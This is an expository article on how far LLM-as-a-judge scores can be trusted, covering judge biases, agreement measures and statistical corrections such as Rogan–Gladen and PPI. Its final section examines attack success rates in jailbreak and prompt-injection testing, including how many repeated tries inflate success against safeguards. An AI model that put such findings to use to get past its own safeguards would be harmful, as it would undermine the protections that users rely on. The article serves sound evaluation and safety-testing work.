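Two language models used as graders can agree with each other and still disagree with people. For files seen as images, the scores from Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But when people scored 24 of these files, the correlation between their scores and Sonnet's was −0.26, and Sonnet's average was 0.49 against their 0.67. On 24 text files, the correlation was 0.79 and the averages were close. With only 24 image files, the negative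 correlation may be due to chance, but it would be unlikely if Sonnet agreed with people as well on images as on text.

Some judge models use only a small part of the scoring scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen judges gave most solutions scores near 10, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS judges used much of the range. An average of 8 could therefore be a poor result from one of these Qwen judges but a good one from a GPT-OSS judge.

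Language model judges can score close to a human expert when the rubric's criteria are narrow. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well agents respond to computer break-ins, and averages the scores of three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A security expert who hadn't seen the judges' scores graded 60 checkpoints, with ten runs for each. The expert's scores differed from the judges' by 0.15 points on average, and by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints. The OpenAI judge was the strictest, so a later study that used it alone would tend to report lower scores for the same work.

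Replacing a benchmark's own grader with a judge can change many verdicts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge assessed transcripts from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents. It repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's built-in scoring only 56.2% of the time, when a coin toss would agree half the time. A score from one grader therefore can't be substituted for a score from the other. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the built-in scoring, since the same paper cites a review of 1,302 web-agent runs in which rule-based scoring missed some successes.

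### Choosing between two answers

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested how stable a comparison between two models is when only the judging changes. The fixed answers came from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini, on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers in both orders under eight sets of instructions, and Yorke ran each set at least twice. In an earlier experiment, Yorke had replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running each once. The table compares some of these changes with rerunning the default setup.

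| Change to the judging | Shift in overall score | Prompts whose outcome changed |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | up to 1.2 points | 21.2% |
| Accuracy takes priority over helpfulness | 0.5 points | 26.9% |
| Verdict without reasoning first | 4.1 points | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 points | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4.0 points | 35.0% |

Rerunning the same judge changed the verdict (win, tie or loss) on a fifth of the prompts, even at temperature zero. The overall score hardly moved because the changes went both ways. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Using Gemini as the judge changed many more verdicts than a rerun did, but those changes also cancelled out almost completely. With Claude as the judge, the changes didn't cancel out, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 4 points lower.

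These results cover one pair of nearly equal models. If a model wins almost every comparison, it has few losses that could turn into wins and offset the wins that turn into losses. But Yorke found that clear wins change much less often than close ones.

Asking the grader for a verdict without reasoning lowered the score, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. The verdict-only instructions also dropped the steps of writing a reference answer and checking for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

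Even a one-point shift in score can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini against the published results of 27 other models. In three runs of the unchanged default setup, it came 11th, 7th and 11th.

Prompts that mean the same thing can also produce different verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yagubyan repeated each evaluation fifty times and took the majority verdict, which removes most of the random variation. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning still changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. The experiment used two judges, both from one provider, so the rate may differ for judges from other providers.

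### Position, length and family

A judge with a position bias tends to pick the answer shown first, or the one shown second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this bias in 21 judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. Without bias, the answer shown first should win half the time. Its share of wins was 0.2 percentage points away from half for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

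If a study always shows the tested model's answer in the same place, a position bias of 19.2 points can turn a score of 50% into 69% or 31%. Showing the judge both orders and averaging the results removes most of this error. A paper should also give the judge's full name, because "Gemini 2.5" could mean a judge with almost no position bias or one with a severe bias.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were highly consistent when they judged the same pairs again, so repeating a run would not have revealed their bias. Consistency also depends on how the grader is prompted. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 changed its result on 18% to 21% of prompts when it reasoned first, but on 2% to 7% when it gave only a verdict. The more consistent setups were not necessarily more accurate.

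Early judges had a reputation for favouring long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. This is encouraging, but it comes from one set of conversations and one prompt. A correlation also can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the content a longer answer may contain. If the shorter answers in the set were better, a bias towards length could go unnoticed.

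A judge may also favour answers from its own developer's models. In Berriche and colleagues' regrading, GPT-5.4 scored its own answers 0.22 points higher than Sonnet did, and those of GPT-OSS, also from OpenAI, 0.20 points higher. It scored the other seven models 0.09 points lower on average than Sonnet did. GPT-5.4 may slightly favour OpenAI's models, or Sonnet may slightly underrate them, but either way the effect is only about 0.3 points. The three judges in *SecRespond* didn't give noticeably higher scores to models from their own families.

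Both studies gave the judges specific criteria or a reference answer. A judge that only picks the answer it prefers has more room for favouritism. This is a particular concern with AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark of 805 instructions. According to Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues in *JudgeArena* (2026), the same version of GPT-4 Turbo is the benchmark's standard judge and wrote its baseline answers. Any preference the judge has for its own writing would lower the score of every other model. The ranking might stay the same, but models whose style resembles GPT-4 Turbo's could still benefit.

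### Arena-Hard's changing judge and baseline

Arena-Hard illustrates how much can change under one name. Lushtaku and colleagues list the original settings of its two main versions:

| | v0.1 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 750 |
| Baseline | GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard, GPT-4.1 as the default in the code |

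Version 2.0 also corrects scores for length and formatting. Two teams could both report version 2.0 scores but use different judges, if one followed the leaderboard and the other ran the code with its default settings.

Lushtaku and colleagues ran several small open models on both versions with the same judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B:

| Model | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 50% |
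| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 53% | 15% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 24% | 4% |

Both columns used the same judge, so the drops of 20 to 38 points must come from the new prompts and the stronger baselines. These drops are far larger than the 4-point difference between Claude's and GPT-4.1's scores in Yorke's experiment. Someone comparing two Arena-Hard scores should therefore check the version before the judge.

These scores come from JudgeArena, a program by Lushtaku and colleagues that runs several such benchmarks with any judge. It keeps the original prompts but asks the judge to score both answers from 0 to 10. It then converts the difference into a probability that one answer is better. A lead of one point gives 57%, and a lead of nine points gives 94%. Arena-Hard instead asks the judge for one of five verdicts and counts a strong preference as three wins. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that, because of this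 difference in scoring, JudgeArena's scores are not directly comparable with the original leaderboards.

JudgeArena saves the settings of each run in a file, much as SacreBLEU prints them in a string. This record is less useful if the judge is no longer available. Lushtaku and colleagues noted that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o, the original judge of a multilingual version of Arena-Hard. They recommend judges with downloadable weights, which researchers can keep.

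A study can closely reproduce a published score when it uses the same settings. Yorke used GPT-4.1 as the judge with Arena-Hard's own scoring method and got 48.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with the published 48.6%.

### Cheap, and often right about the broad order

The main argument for judges is that they make evaluations affordable. In Lushtaku and colleagues' tests, 1,000 comparisons cost $0.25 with Gemma 4 31B and $4.16 with the most expensive judge. Paying people to read the same answers would cost far more and take longer. A judge can also grade less rigidly than the matching it replaces. *JudgeSense* cites researchers who argue that rigid grading causes much of models' apparent sensitivity to question wording, and that scores vary less when a judge reads the answers.

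Defenders also argue that the choice of judge rarely affects the ranking. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for agents that analyse data, tried several judges on 50 examples, and most of them ranked the agents identically. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests research agents, compared three judges on 20 tasks and found rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. The models that changed places were mostly neighbours in the ranking. With seven models, a single swap of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.96. Berriche and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between their two judges' rankings of nine models.

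As with a new test set, a new judge is more likely to reorder models that are close together. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges' rankings of 20 strong, closely matched models with rankings based on human votes. The correlations for general-purpose judges ranged from 0.67 to 0.78, with wide margins of error (for one judge, the 95% interval ran from 0.29 to 0.92). With so few models so close together, even a good judge can't establish the order reliably.

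The human votes are themselves a noisy standard. Lushtaku and colleagues measured agreement on individual comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges' kappa with the human voters was at most 0.17, but the researchers reached only 0.2 when they judged 200 prompts themselves. A judge can therefore have a low kappa because people disagree about which answer is better.

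The choice of judge matters more when there is an objectively correct answer. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on JudgeBench, where the better answer is the correct one. The best judge picked it 96% of the time and the worst 65%. On a benchmark based on human preferences, the same judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on the preference benchmark and 20th on JudgeBench, so doing well on one kind of task is weak evidence that a judge will do well on another.

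The evidence about rankings supports using one judge for all the models in a study, but not comparing scores from different judges, because two judges can rank every model identically while one scores them all 10 points higher. If both studies have published their models' answers, anyone can remove this difference by having one judge grade both sets. With 500 answers per set, that would cost well under a dollar at Gemma's price.

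## Measuring a judge's errors and correcting for them

Even when one judge grades every model's answers, the share it accepts can be far from the share that is correct. Two rates describe its errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a share p of a model's answers is correct, the judge's expected score is

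judged score = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose a model answers 610 of 1,000 questions correctly, so its true accuracy is 61%. A lenient judge with a TPR of 0.92 and an FPR of 0.15 accepts about 561 of the correct answers and 59 of the wrong ones, for a score of 62%. A strict judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 accepts 488 of the correct answers and about 20 of the wrong ones, so the same answers score 51%, 11 points lower.

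The lenient judge's score is close to the true accuracy only because the 59 wrong answers it accepts nearly offset the 49 correct answers it rejects. But the same judge would score a model that is right 30% of the time at 38%, and one that is right 95% of the time at 88%. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, an imperfect judge overrates models below a certain accuracy and underrates those above it. That accuracy is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 65% for the lenient judge and 20% for the strict one.

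Judge errors also shrink the measured gaps between models. If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both models, the expected gap between their judged scores is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the lenient judge, a true lead of 10 points becomes an expected lead of 7.7 points.

### Recovering the true score

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (judged score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the lenient judge this is (0.62 − 0.15) / 0.77, and for the strict judge (0.51 − 0.05) / 0.75. Both come to 61%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language model judges. It can't work if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

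To estimate the rates, people have to grade some answers that the judge has also graded. Suppose they grade 200 of the model's answers and find 122 correct and 78 wrong. The strict judge accepted 98 of the correct ones (80.3%) and 4 of the wrong ones (5.1%). It also accepted 510 of another 1,000 answers (51.0%). The corrected score is (0.510 − 0.051) / (0.803 − 0.051), or 61%.

This estimate has three sources of chance error: the judged score and each of the two rates. Lee and colleagues give a formula that amounts to this standard error:

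√( s(1 − s)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ) / (TPR − FPR)

Here, s is the judged score on n answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the human-labelled sample. In the example, the standard error is 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from 53.5% to 68.5%. An interval that ignores the judge's errors would run from 48% to 54%, which is less than half as wide and does not contain the true accuracy.

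Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with rates of 0.90 and 0.30, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few accuracy values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval, which is adjusted slightly for small samples, contained it about 95% of the time.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same formula to convert a pass mark from a limit on a model's true failure rate to a limit on the share of its answers that the judge flags as failures. If a judge flags 92% of real failures and 15% of acceptable answers, a 10% limit on true failures becomes a limit of about 23% on flagged answers.

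Even when the correction removes the bias, the human labels alone can give a more precise estimate. In the example, the 200 labels alone give an estimate of 61% with a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the corrected judge. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the corrected estimate's standard error would fall only to 3.2. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers, and none gave a better estimate than human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

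### Why agreement with people can mislead

Papers often report only a judge's rate of agreement with people. In the opening example, the lenient judge agrees with the correct verdict on 89% of answers and the strict judge on 86%. Readers can't tell from those figures that the scores the two judges give differ by 11 points.

Raw agreement is especially flattering when most answers are correct. Suppose people and a judge grade the same 100 answers:

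| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 87 | 7 | 94 |
| Judge rejects | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, although the judge accepted seven of the ten wrong ones. A judge that accepted everything without reading it would also agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

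kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge had accepted 94% of the answers at random, it would have agreed with people on 94% of the 90 correct answers and 6% of the 10 wrong ones, or 85.2 in all. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or 0.32, which researchers conventionally call only "fair" agreement.

*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) found a similar contrast in an audit of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of three judges agreed with the human labels on 80% of 300 translations, but kappa was 0.42. One judge, Kimi K2.6, agreed 77% of the time but caught only a third of the translations that contained errors.

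*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that kappa depends on how common each verdict is. The strict judge has a kappa of 0.72 on a model that is right 61% of the time and 0.27 on one that is right 95% of the time, although its error rates are the same on both. The paper prefers Youden's J, which equals TPR − FPR and doesn't have this problem. But J is 0.77 for the lenient judge and 0.75 for the strict one, so it doesn't reveal the 11-point difference either, and readers need both TPR and FPR to see it.

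High agreement doesn't justify running significance tests on raw judge scores, as Arawjo (2026) shows in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. With enough answers, even a small difference in how the judge treats two models will produce a significant result, which can be mistaken for a difference between the models. For many agreement measures in Arawjo's simulations, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial" agreement produced a highly significant result that was entirely false.

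### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses the human labels more efficiently. It estimates the average gap between the judge and people on the labelled answers, then adds that gap to the judge's score on the rest:

estimate = judge's score on unlabelled answers + (people's score − judge's score on labelled answers)

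For the strict judge, this is 51% + (61% − 51%), or 61%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

estimate = people's score on labelled answers + w × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

The judge's verdicts help because they show whether the labelled sample was easier than average by chance. Suppose the strict judge had accepted 54% of the labelled answers but only 51% of the others. The labelled answers were then probably a little better than average, and the human score should come down. The correction is the 3-point gap multiplied by the weight w, which the method sets to make the chance error as small as possible. Here the best weight is about 0.6, so the estimate would fall by about 1.8 points. If the judge is useless, the weight is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

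The table applies each method to the strict judge, with 200 human labels and 1,000 other judged answers. The margins are for 95% intervals.

| Method | What people must label | Main assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judged score | Nothing | The judge's two kinds of error cancel out | 51% ± 3.1 |
| Human labels alone | A random sample of the model's answers | The sample represents the rest | 61% ± 6.8 |
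| Rogan–Gladen | Correct and wrong answers, possibly from another model | The judge's TPR and FPR are the same on labelled and unlabelled answers | 61% ± 7.5 |
| PPI | A random sample of the model's answers | The average gap between judge and people is the same on labelled and unlabelled answers | 61% ± 5.9 |
| PPI++ | A random sample of the model's answers | As for PPI | 61% ± 5.0 |

With PPI++, the 200 labels are as informative as about 360 labels without a judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large random samples, and that no method does better than PPI++ when verdicts are either right or wrong. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with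 PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen divides by TPR − FPR, which was only 0.14 to 0.46 for these judges, and dividing by 0.14 makes every error about seven times larger.

Lee and colleagues emphasise that Rogan–Gladen, unlike PPI, stays valid when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the new model's answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both. Suppose the 200 labels come from an older model that was right only 40% of the time. The strict judge would have scored that model at 35%, which is 5 points too low. PPI would then add 5 points to the new model's 51% and give 56%, which is 5 points too low, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 61%.

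The measured gap also depends on which answers people label. If they label only answers that were difficult for the judge, the gap won't apply to the rest. Most of these methods assume that earlier results didn't affect which answers people labeled next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which develops a ranking method for cases where they did.

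PPI can also estimate the difference between two systems directly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies it to machine translation. For each text, the paper takes the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about the squared correlation between these two differences.

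### How many labels a judge can save

Judge verdicts can replace only some of the human labels an evaluation needs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, with randomly sampled answers and yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can make a human label worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This limit holds even with unlimited judge verdicts.

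They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time, but grades the model's answers correctly no more often than the model answers the questions correctly. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed. These conditions usually hold when an older model judges a newer, better one on a task where judging is about as hard as answering.

For example, when the model is right 61% of the time, the lenient judge could make each human label worth up to 2.5 labels used without a judge. If the model were instead right on 920 of 1,000 questions, the judge would reject about 74 correct answers and 68 wrong ones. More than half of its rejections would be mistakes, and each human label would be worth at most 1.6 labels used without a judge.

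In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench, the gain with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Having the judge give a probability instead increased the gain somewhat.

The limit is looser when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is a factor of four. A judge that only has to compare a year with a reference answer may make far fewer. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and calls judges with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

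### When error rates differ between models

The main objection to correcting scores is that error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Suppose a judge marks as correct 92% of model A's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, but 80% of model B's right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. If both models are right 61% of the time, A scores 62% and B scores 51%. Correcting both scores with A's rates gives 61% for A and 46% for B, so the false gap grows from 11 to 15 points.

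One reason for such differences is that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) graded models using another model's answers as the key. A judge used this way accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake itself. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how unequal error rates distort comparisons in safety testing.

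*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the corrections on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judged scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
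| Rogan–Gladen, same rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the better model was almost 13 points behind on raw scores and 33 points behind after the shared correction. The judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Labeled answers from each model would have revealed the problem in advance. In mathematics, the difference between the models' rates was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. A difference that small therefore doesn't make shared rates safe, particularly when the models are close.

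PPI++ with separate labels did best, but its interval for biology still did not contain the true lead. When the judge is this weak, the method relies almost entirely on the human labels. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such cases rather than looking for a better formula.

A judge's error rates can also vary among one model's answers, for instance if the judge is less reliable on long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for this by estimating the rates separately for different groups of answers, which requires enough labels in each group.

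Labelling each model's answers separately removes the need to assume that the judge's error rates are equal across models, but it takes more labels as models are added. At 200 labels each, two models need 400 and ten need 2,000, while shared rates would need only 200. If grading an answer takes three minutes, 2,000 labels take 100 hours. Even 200 labels per model are too few to detect small differences. With the strict judge and PPI++, the margin of error on the gap between two models would be about 7 points if the errors in their estimates were independent. Labelling both models' answers to the same questions usually narrows that margin.

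Some researchers try to do without human labels by comparing several imperfect graders. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that this can work if the graders' errors are independent once the true answer and features such as the item's difficulty are taken into account. This is a strong assumption for language models, which often make the same mistakes.

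### When people disagree about what is correct

All corrections that use human labels assume the labels are correct. If 5% of a model's answers are hedged, and one team's graders accept them all while another team's reject them all, the model's human-graded scores will be 5 points apart. The gap will remain even if each team corrects its judge perfectly, and more labels won't close it, because the teams count different answers as correct.

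*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines tasks where more than one rating may be reasonable, such as rating how helpful or toxic a text is. Studies usually make each person choose one rating and then combine the choices into a single label. The paper found that the judges that looked best by this method could be among the worst when the validation allowed several correct ratings. People and judges settle ambiguous cases differently when they have to pick one rating. Written rules for borderline answers reduce this disagreement, and collecting several ratings per answer shows how much remains.

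A study that corrects its judge's scores should therefore publish the grading rules with its numbers. Fiedler also recommends reporting whether a score is raw or corrected, the correction method, the judge's error rates, the number of labels and whether the labeled answers came from the tested model. For the strict judge, a full report would give a raw score of 51% and a PPI++ estimate of 61%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 66%. It would also give the judge's TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.05, with an interval for each, and state that the estimate uses 200 labels of this model's answers.

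## Attack success rates in safety testing: a worked case

Safety testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to give an answer that the grader counts as harmful. The attack is usually a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Companies and researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, that a safeguard works, or that one attack is stronger than others. Like other benchmark scores, the rate depends on the items, the setup, the counting rule and the grader.

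A widely quoted rate from early 2025 comes from a test of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Dyos (2025) covered in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. According to SecurityWeek, the technology company Cisco ran an automatic attack on R1 with 50 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and all 50 attempts succeeded. The attack's success rate was 26% against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% against the other models.

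Cisco used only 50 of HarmBench's 400 test requests, so the rate on the full set could be anywhere from 12.5% to 100%. If Cisco drew the 50 at random, the full rate is very probably above 93%. Chance also can't explain the 74-point gap between R1 and o1. But readers can't tell from the percentages how many tries the attack had at each request, whether all the requests were harmful, or what kind of answer counted as a success. Each of these can change an attack success rate by tens of points.

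### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. If 65% of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40% survive three years on the standard treatment, the figures don't show which is better, however many patients take part.

They propose two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures its quantity. To define that quantity, testers have to state what counts as a harmful answer, what wider population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries the attacker gets.

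A precise definition of a harmful answer can still be a bad one. If testers counted an answer as harmful whenever it contained the word "hibiscus", they could measure harmful answers perfectly but would learn nothing about safety.

A comparison can be valid even when the procedures differ. To compare toxic speech in English and French, for instance, testers need the same definition of toxicity but separate test material for each language.

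### One try against 392

In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established method on 31%, against the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two success rates were calculated differently. The established method got a single answer to each request. The new method collected 392 answers to each request, a scoring model picked the one that looked most harmful, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that answer. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests on which at least one of 392 tries worked.

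Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success. The chance that all 392 tries fail is 0.99^392, or about 2%, so the method succeeds on about 98% of requests. If all requests were equally hard, a chance of less than 0.6% per try would be enough to produce the published 89%.

When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the new method on the same model, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all its settings. That is lower than the rival's 31%, so the new method may be weaker on a single try. But the two figures come from separate runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

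The settings did change how the successes were spread across requests. When two attacks have the same single-try success rate, repeated tries help an attack that sometimes works on every request far more than one that always works on the same few.

Repeating an unmodified request can therefore be hard to beat. A large study compared 17 attack methods, most with about 50 tries per request, with unmodified requests that got one try. On one of the safest models in that study, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time, while the best method reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave the unmodified requests 50 tries on the same model, under a more favourable setting, and their success rate rose to 83%. The judges were not identical, so the 5-point difference from the best method means little, but much of the methods' apparent advantage may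 have come from the extra tries.

The ranking of two attacks can also reverse when the test setup changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on the same model with the same 50 requests. The first attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and the second on 64% with up to 25. When each was allowed at most five answers per request, the first rose to 66% and the second fell to 16%. The change also reduced the second attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

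Developers can show how repeated tries affect an attack's success rate by publishing rates for several numbers of tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives such rates for prompt injections, which use hidden instructions to try to take control of a model. The last column below shows what the rates would be if every attack had the same 4.7% chance of success on each try.

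| Tries | Measured success rate | Rate at a constant 4.7% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some cases are much harder for the attacker than others.

Attack success rates also depend on the test environment, so very different rates can be correct for the same model. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. In another environment, attacks on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with extra safeguards.

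Companies don't report attack success rates in the same way. A June 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic published rates for several different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI published a single score from an internal test of known attacks. Google published no such results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used a different benchmark, so the four companies can't be ranked from what they published.

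### Requests that break no rule

The study of 17 attack methods used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories based on companies' usage policies. Even without an attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with 80% to 94% of those in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not really harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would clearly not violate it for two, and was borderline for the other seven. Most of the ten are questions about whether the model *can* help with some campaign task, and they don't name a candidate or a cause. A model that answers yes and asks for details has not produced any campaign material.

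Llama 3, one of the models in the study, refused the one request that clearly violated the policy. A model that refused only that request and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90% in this category without clearly breaking the policy. The study reported rates above 80% here for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as successes against an explicit OpenAI ban.

Rates for different categories are hard to compare even when all the requests are harmful. If one category contains mild requests and another extreme ones, a model will probably comply more often with the mild ones, even if its safeguards handle that subject better. A comparison would make sense if testers drew the requests in each category from real use, because the rates would then describe how often the model complies with what people actually ask.

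### Equal accuracy, unequal rates

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each produce a harmful answer half the time. The judge labels about 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it reports an attack success rate of 46% for system A and 60% for system B. The reported rates differ because the judge's true-positive rate (the share of harmful answers it flags) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless answers it flags) are not the same for both systems.

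The judge's error rates follow from these figures. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, its accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR:

(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = 0.80, so TPR − FPR = 0.60

Under the judge-error formula, the reported rate is the average of TPR and FPR, so the two add up to 0.92 for system A and 1.20 for system B. TPR exceeds FPR by 0.60 for both systems. System A therefore has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and system B has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. The table shows the result for 100 answers from each system.

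| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

If a paper reported only the judge's accuracy, readers would have no reason to doubt the 14-point gap. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and each attack, which papers rarely do.

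The same problem occurs with real models. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion noticed in 2024 that their judges often mistook one model's style of safe answer for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

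False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 50 tries will produce a false success on 39.5% of requests. With 392 tries the figure is 98%, the same as for an attack that really works on 1% of tries. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they are concentrated on the same few requests, fewer requests are affected.

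### Keywords, classifiers and model judges

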